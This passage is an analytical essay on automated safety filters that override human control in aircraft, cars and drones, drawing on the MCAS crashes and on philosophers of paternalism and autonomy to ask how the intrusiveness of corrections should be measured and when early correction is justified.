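Both kinds of correction depend on knowing the state of the machine. Boeing gave the 737 MAX airliner a system called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). It pushed the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air grew too large, since too large an angle makes an aircraft stall. MCAS took this angle from a single sensor. On flights in October 2018 and March 2019, the sensor read far too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

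Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, attribute MCAS's repeated interventions to faulty sensor data combined with a fixed division of authority between the pilots and the system. MCAS kept the same authority no matter how often the pilots countered it.

MCAS was supposed to act before a stall, but the crashes don't show that filters should wait for a limit. A filter that waits would also intervene if a sensor wrongly showed the aircraft beyond the limit. In the car example, a distance sensor stuck at 10 metres would make every filter brake immediately, because the car needs 25 metres to stop.

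Timing matters more when the error is small. Suppose the sensor gives four-fifths of the true distance. The last-resort filter then brakes 31 metres from the wall instead of 25, so it still never interferes with a driver who brakes at 50 metres. A filter that is supposed to wait until 50 metres would start at about 62 and correct that driver needlessly. But the last-resort filter must be able to brake at 8 m/s², and a false reading could make it brake that hard when there is no need. The steady filter needs only 2 m/s², so a designer could limit it to that.

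Limiting each correction isn't enough if corrections accumulate. Each time MCAS acted, it moved the tailplane further, until the pilots could no longer overcome the total movement. Boeing later redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors, act only once for each high reading, and let the pilots overpower it with the control column, though these changes don't make it act later.

Auto GCAS has comparable safeguards. It doesn't act if a subsystem it relies on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a navigation fault, which might otherwise lead it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. The pilot can also interrupt it. The difference between its record and that of MCAS is due more to these safeguards than to the timing.

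Uzun and Yildiz mainly address a subtler fault. Some systems decide how much to help by monitoring the pilot's workload. Unsafe help changes the flight, which changes the workload, and the system may then classify the unsafe help as acceptable. To prevent this, Uzun and Yildiz run a model of the same pilot and aircraft without any help and use it to set the workload limits. A filter then makes the smallest change to the *automation's* command that keeps the real flight close to the modelled unaided flight. Switching the automation off is always permitted.

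In simulations of an F-16 whose automation gave seriously unsafe help, this method kept the workload limits from drifting. It depends on a good model of the pilot, which is hard to obtain for the same reasons that commands are hard to forecast. It would still be a useful check on any filter that learns to forecast a person's commands while also correcting them.

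## How intrusion on a person should be counted

In many of these tests, which filter intrudes less depends on how one counts the corrections. More experiments won't settle how to count them, because each measure rests on a moral assumption about what is bad about being corrected.

### The assumption behind each measure

| Measure | Moral assumption | Awkward consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Summed squares | One large override is worse than many small ones that add up to the same total | Constant tiny corrections count for almost nothing |
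| Total magnitude | Every unit of correction is equally bad, however it is spread | A sudden takeover counts no more than the same amount of gentle trimming |
| Largest correction | Only the worst moment matters | After one large override, others of the same size count for nothing |
| Number or duration | Every override is equally bad | A touch on the brakes counts as much as a full takeover |
| Reported sense of control | People can judge for themselves how far a filter has intruded | A correction that nobody notices counts for nothing |

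The first four measures belong to one family, in which we raise the size of each correction to a power q and add the results. Setting q to 0 counts the corrections, 1 gives their total magnitude, and 2 gives the sum of their squares. As q grows, the ranking depends more on the largest correction. The moral question is how much worse a correction becomes when its size doubles; with summed squares, it becomes four times as bad.

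The value of q affects which filter intrudes less. If we treat all of a filter's corrections as equal in size, the earlier filter in the 83-driver racing trial intruded less than the last-resort filter for any q above about 0.46. In the Crazyflie drone trial, the ten-step filter intruded less than the one-step filter only for q above about 1.1. Someone who thinks a correction twice as large is exactly twice as bad (q = 1) should therefore prefer the earlier filter in the racing trial but, by a narrow margin, the one-step filter in the drone trial.

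Summing the squares of corrections gives little weight to a filter that makes small corrections all the time. A total correction of 4 spread equally over 400 steps has a sum of squares of 0.04, compared with 16 for a single correction of 4. A filter could therefore guide a car all the way round a track in tiny steps and score close to zero. Engineers often square corrections because the sum is then easy to minimise, so their choice need not reflect a view about how much the corrections intrude on a person.

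None of these measures reflects the purpose of the command. In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin discusses when a state may restrict people's liberty for their own good, and asks how important being free of the restriction is to the activity and how important the activity is to the person. A seat belt hardly affects the enjoyment of driving, but a ban on mountain climbing takes away something that may be central to a climber's life. Dworkin also lists sports-car racing among the activities whose risks people may be entitled to take. Choosing when to brake is much of the point of racing, so an early correction takes more from a racing driver than the same correction takes from a commuter.

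### Interfering only when necessary

On one view, which can be called the *necessity view*, a filter may change a command only when it has to. Changing a command that is still safe wrongs the person, even if it makes later corrections smaller.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reject a penalty on rapid changes in input because it changes commands that don't threaten to violate any constraint, which they say is not the purpose of a safety filter. Yet they designed their own multi-step filter to intervene "early and proactively", so it changes commands that an ordinary filter would still let through. They can defend this only if a correction counts as necessary when some correction will be needed soon, even if none is needed yet.

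Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, gives the necessity view a philosophical basis. Among several meanings of autonomy, he distinguishes the capacity to govern oneself, which people have to different degrees, from the authority to govern oneself, which he models on the sovereignty of a state and regards as absolute within its boundaries. Sovereignty is "an all or nothing concept" (Feinberg, quoted in Malm, 2005), so even slight interference violates it, however great the harm prevented. To extend Feinberg's analogy, a foreign patrol violates a country's border even if it saves the country from a larger invasion later.

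However, Feinberg's protection covers only voluntary conduct that mainly concerns the person acting. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that he accepts preventing self-harm as a good reason to interfere when the conduct is not substantially voluntary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives John Stuart Mill's example of someone about to cross a damaged bridge. If we can't warn them, we may hold them back to find out whether they know about the damage.

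Most drivers heading for a wall do not want to hit it, so Feinberg's theory allows a last-resort override. An early correction is harder to justify, because a driver who coasts 100 metres from the wall may be doing so deliberately, intending to brake at 50 metres.

The last-resort filter would prevent the crash even without an early correction. Apart from comfort and the need for a safety margin, the only reason to correct early is therefore to reduce later interference. This differs from most debates about paternalism, where the alternative to interfering is to let the harm happen.

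Philosophers have studied whether someone may infringe a right in order to prevent more infringements of the same kind. Burri (2016), in *Personal Sovereignty and Our Moral Rights to Non-Interference*, discusses a case in which a killer has sent a runaway trolley towards five people. You could stop it by pushing a large man into its path, which would kill him. Most people think you may not, even though killing him would prevent five killings.

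Burri defends Frances Kamm's explanation, in which a right against interference expresses a person's standing as someone with the main say over their own body and mind. Violating the right disregards this standing but doesn't lower it, so the purpose of the right is not to minimize the number of violations. Michael Otsuka objects that sovereignty over oneself also includes the authority to enforce one's rights, which might sometimes justify harming a bystander. Burri agrees that sovereignty includes enforcement but denies that it extends to harming innocent third parties.

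The argument only partly applies to safety filters, because the man on the bridge would die for other people's benefit, whereas the driver who bears an early correction also gains from it. An absolute ban on early correction is therefore less convincing. But if the driver should have the main say, the driver rather than the engineer should decide whether to accept a small correction now to avoid a larger one later.

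Defenders of the necessity view can also argue that a last-moment override does not wrong the driver if it stops an accident the driver never wanted. An unnecessary early correction would then be a wrong done to avoid something permissible. But even permissible interference can be worth avoiding. A surgeon may rightly operate on an unconscious patient, but it would have been better if the patient had not needed the operation.

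### Directing one's course overall

On the *self-direction view*, intrusion depends on how far people direct their course as a whole. A small early change that prevents a large override later therefore respects them more than waiting does.

Young (1982), in *Autonomy and Paternalism*, distinguishes *occurrent autonomy*, directing oneself in a particular situation, from *dispositional autonomy*, directing one's life over time. Young notes that people usually appeal to self-determination to oppose interference with informed, voluntary choices. But it can also count in favour of interference, because overriding a single choice may protect someone's ability to direct the rest of their life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of keeping people from taking drugs that would destroy their minds.

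Young's distinction between occurrent and dispositional autonomy concerns whole lives, so a single drive should not be treated as a person's overall course. A crash could end a driver's plans for life, while 2.5 seconds of hard braking will not. Early and late filters both prevent the crash, so both protect dispositional autonomy. The distinction therefore supports having a filter but gives little support to correcting early.

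Archard (2014), in *Informed Consent*, goes further and argues that autonomy merits respect only for "critical life choices". He thinks taking a mouth swab from someone without consent is wrong because it trespasses on their body, not because it violates their autonomy. By this standard, neither an early nor a late correction affects a driver's autonomy much. But a motor that turns the wheel under the driver's hands might come closer to trespass than a computer that quietly adjusts the brakes.

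In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch applies autonomy to single actions as well as whole lives. He distinguishes *sovereignty*, having the final word, from *non-alienation*, living by one's deepest commitments. If a dieter reaches for a dessert and their son takes it away, the son upholds the diet but deprives the dieter of the final word. A filter does much the same to a driver who wants to stay on the track but is going too fast.

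Enoch adds that full autonomy requires things to go as the person wants *because* the person had the final word, just as an archer's full achievement is to hit the target through skill and not by luck. With a last-resort filter, a car gets round most corners because the driver braked in time, whereas with an early filter, the filter is part of the reason at many corners.

That seems to favour waiting, but Enoch also holds that autonomy comes in degrees. At a corner where the last-resort filter takes over, the driver's own braking explains almost none of the result. If an early filter adds a little braking to the driver's own, the driver's skill still explains most of it. Enoch's theory therefore does not clearly favour either approach, but it suggests another measure, which is how much of each success is due to the person.

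The "autonomy-enhancing paternalism" of Binder and Lades (2014) is a modern view similar to the self-direction view, and it aims to support people's ability to make autonomous choices. By this standard, it also matters how a filter affects what the driver can do without it. A filter that intervenes early and leaves the driver unable to judge a braking point would do badly, however small its corrections.

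### Three drivers

The two views disagree less often than one might expect. Suppose three drivers are each 100 metres from the wall, coasting towards it at 20 m/s. One is asleep, one will brake at 50 metres, and one has misjudged the distance and will brake too late.

The sleeping driver isn't deciding anything, so braking overrides no decision, whether it comes early or late. Early braking makes the sum of squares much smaller, but it improves comfort and safety, not respect for the driver's choices. The sums therefore favour early correction most clearly when correction hardly affects the person's self-direction.

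On either view, the filter should not correct the driver who will brake at 50 metres, since the correction would be unnecessary and would not reduce later intervention. The views differ only on the driver who has misjudged the distance. On the self-direction view, the filter should slow the car slightly now to leave more of the stop to the driver, while on the necessity view it should wait.

In practice, the filter can't distinguish the three drivers, so it needs one policy for all of them. Dworkin puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to interfere. He adapts a legal maxim to say it is better for ten people to ruin themselves than for one to lose their liberty unjustly. The burden should be heavier still for early correction, because a working last-resort filter can wait without letting anyone be ruined.

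Dworkin also requires the state to use any alternative that achieves the same end without restricting liberty, even at great expense or inconvenience. An early warning is such an alternative for the driver who has misjudged the distance, and it leaves the decision with the driver. But a warning won't wake every sleeping driver or suit every machine, and too many warnings become a nuisance.

The necessity view seems less attractive when waiting leads to a correction that never ends, as when the machine halts in front of a round obstacle. Someone who wants to reach the other side would surely prefer being pushed sideways to standing still.

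### Is agency a matter of degree?

Oh and colleagues designed their racing trial on the premise that agency is "a game of degree", in which how much a filter intervenes matters, not whether it intervenes at all. They therefore measure the size of each correction. They base the premise on research in psychology and robotics that interprets agency as the match between what people intend to do and what they do.

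Many philosophers agree that autonomy comes in degrees. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* describes personal autonomy this way because it depends on outside conditions and on abilities such as self-control, all of which can be stronger or weaker. This also fits common sense, since a small steering correction takes less autonomy from a driver than a complete takeover.

The main objection is that the premise covers only one of Feinberg's meanings of autonomy. A driver's control over the car may well be a matter of degree, but whether the filter had any right to interfere is a different question. If the driver never agreed to it, a small correction is as unauthorised as a large one. Feinberg's supporters can say that every unauthorised correction is a wrong and still accept that larger ones are worse.

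Even if agency comes in degrees, the size of a correction may be a poor measure of it. A few degrees of steering can decide whether an overtaking attempt succeeds, while a larger correction on an empty straight may change nothing the driver cares about. People also usually intend results rather than particular pedal positions. In the joystick trial by Chaubey and colleagues, people felt that the robot followed their actions more accurately with a filter that sometimes changed them.

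Which filter preserved more agency in the racing trial depends on how intrusion is counted. If it is counted by the size of the corrections, the earlier filter did better, because its average correction was smaller. If every intervention counts equally, whatever its size, the last-resort filter did better, because it acted for less of the time. The drivers rated the earlier filter higher, and their ratings don't depend on how intrusion is counted. However, they had volunteered and knew that an AI might assist them, so the trial can't show how people would judge corrections they had never agreed to.

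### Corrections that nobody notices

An abrupt override is at least obvious, so the driver can object to it, learn from it or switch the filter off. The driver may mistake a small early correction for slight sluggishness in the car.

A similar debate concerns *nudges*, which change how a choice is presented without removing any option, such as putting salads at eye level in a cafeteria. A safety filter blocks some commands entirely, so it isn't a nudge in this sense. But critics of nudges also worry about influence that people don't notice.

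The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three levels of transparency. At the lowest, people can see the feature that influences them, such as the position of the salads in a cafeteria. At the next, they also know that someone put it there on purpose, and why. At the highest, they know how it influences them. A sudden takeover by a safety filter reaches at least the lowest level even if the designer does nothing to reveal it, but a small correction may not.

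In one of the encyclopedia's examples, lane lines painted closer together before a sharp bend make drivers feel that they are going faster, so they slow down. Because the drivers change their own commands, a filter that compared the command with the applied input would record a correction of zero, even though someone had deliberately altered the drivers' behaviour. None of the measures based on corrections can detect this kind of influence.

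Sunstein argues in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that nudges can promote autonomy and that some influence is unavoidable, since every website has a design. Cars also influence people unavoidably, because a brake pedal must have some stiffness, and that affects how hard people brake. A safety filter's influence is avoidable, though, because a car can work without one. Enoch adds that intention often matters. If a cafeteria owner hides the bacon to change what people eat, their choice is less autonomous than if the bacon had ended up in the same place by chance.

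Constant small interventions can also be disrespectful, even if they don't damage a person's abilities. *Constructing the Inner Citadel* describes parents who keep pre-empting their adolescent child's choices by secretly buying clothes and other things as surprises. The child can still think independently, but the parents act as if the child couldn't. A filter that trims an expert driver's commands on every approach to a corner treats the driver in much the same way.

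Reported sense of control is the measure most open to abuse, because a designer could improve the ratings by making corrections harder to notice. In the racing trial, on-screen arrows showed drivers the corrections, so their ratings are weak evidence about hidden ones. Oh and colleagues also warn that the arrows may change how people drive.

Telling people about an influence need not make it less effective. The encyclopedia reports a study of end-of-life care in which a default option worked just as well when people knew why it was there. But knowing about a filter's correction doesn't let a driver refuse it, so the driver needs to be able to adjust the filter or turn it off, as well as see what it is doing.

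### Choosing the setting in advance

If the driver chooses the filter's setting before the trip, the filter's corrections are not paternalistic by the encyclopedia's definition, which covers only interference without consent. Dworkin's example is Odysseus, who told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders because he knew the Sirens' song would change his mind. A driver who switches on a last-resort filter gives a similar instruction.

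Dworkin also argues that rational people would accept some restrictions as insurance against decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible. Failing to brake 25 metres from a wall fits that description, but coasting at 100 metres does not, because the driver can still avoid the wall. The argument therefore supports last-resort filters better than early ones. Someone may still want an early filter, but a designer shouldn't assume that they do.

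Feinberg's comparison with states suggests that the driver should also be able to take back control. A sovereign government can grant a region home rule and remain sovereign because it can revoke the grant. A driver who can switch the filter off delegates control in the same way. However, Odysseus deliberately gave up that option, and a driver who panics may switch the filter off when it is most needed.

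An earlier choice seems to deserve more authority over a later one when the person has become less able to decide. *Autonomy and the Demented Self* considers people who decide, while competent, how others should treat them if they develop dementia. It regards this as autonomy, not paternalism, assuming that both stages belong to one person's life. But a driver is usually as competent as when they chose the setting and knows more about the situation, so the earlier choice has little claim to overrule them when they have plenty of time to think. In the last half-second before a crash, the earlier choice may be the best guide to what they want.

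Consent also requires understanding. Most drivers do not know what a decay rate of 0.3 means, and someone who picks a "gentle" setting may not realise that the filter will act more often. Zhang and Tron's method, in which a drone operator felt the forces again and adjusted them, comes closer to informed consent. Leaving a factory setting alone is much weaker evidence of consent, because the IIHS surveys suggest that some drivers may do so only to avoid going through a menu.

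The person who chooses the filter's setting isn't always the driver. An employer may choose it for a whole fleet, and a parent may choose it for a teenager. Passengers and pedestrians also have an interest in when a car brakes, and a driver can't waive their safety by choosing a setting that brakes later.

A person who consents to a filter may lose some autonomy even if the filter doesn't wrong them. Enoch holds that even a nudge that someone knows about and accepts slightly reduces their autonomy, although it often wrongs nobody. A designer who has the driver's consent therefore still has a reason to choose the less intrusive of two acceptable filters, and needs a way to compare how intrusive they are.

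One way to choose the exponent q is to ask the driver. If a driver finds eight corrections of size 1 as bad as one correction of size 4, their q is 1.5, because 4 to the power of 1.5 is 8. The same driver might answer differently on a racetrack than on the way to work.
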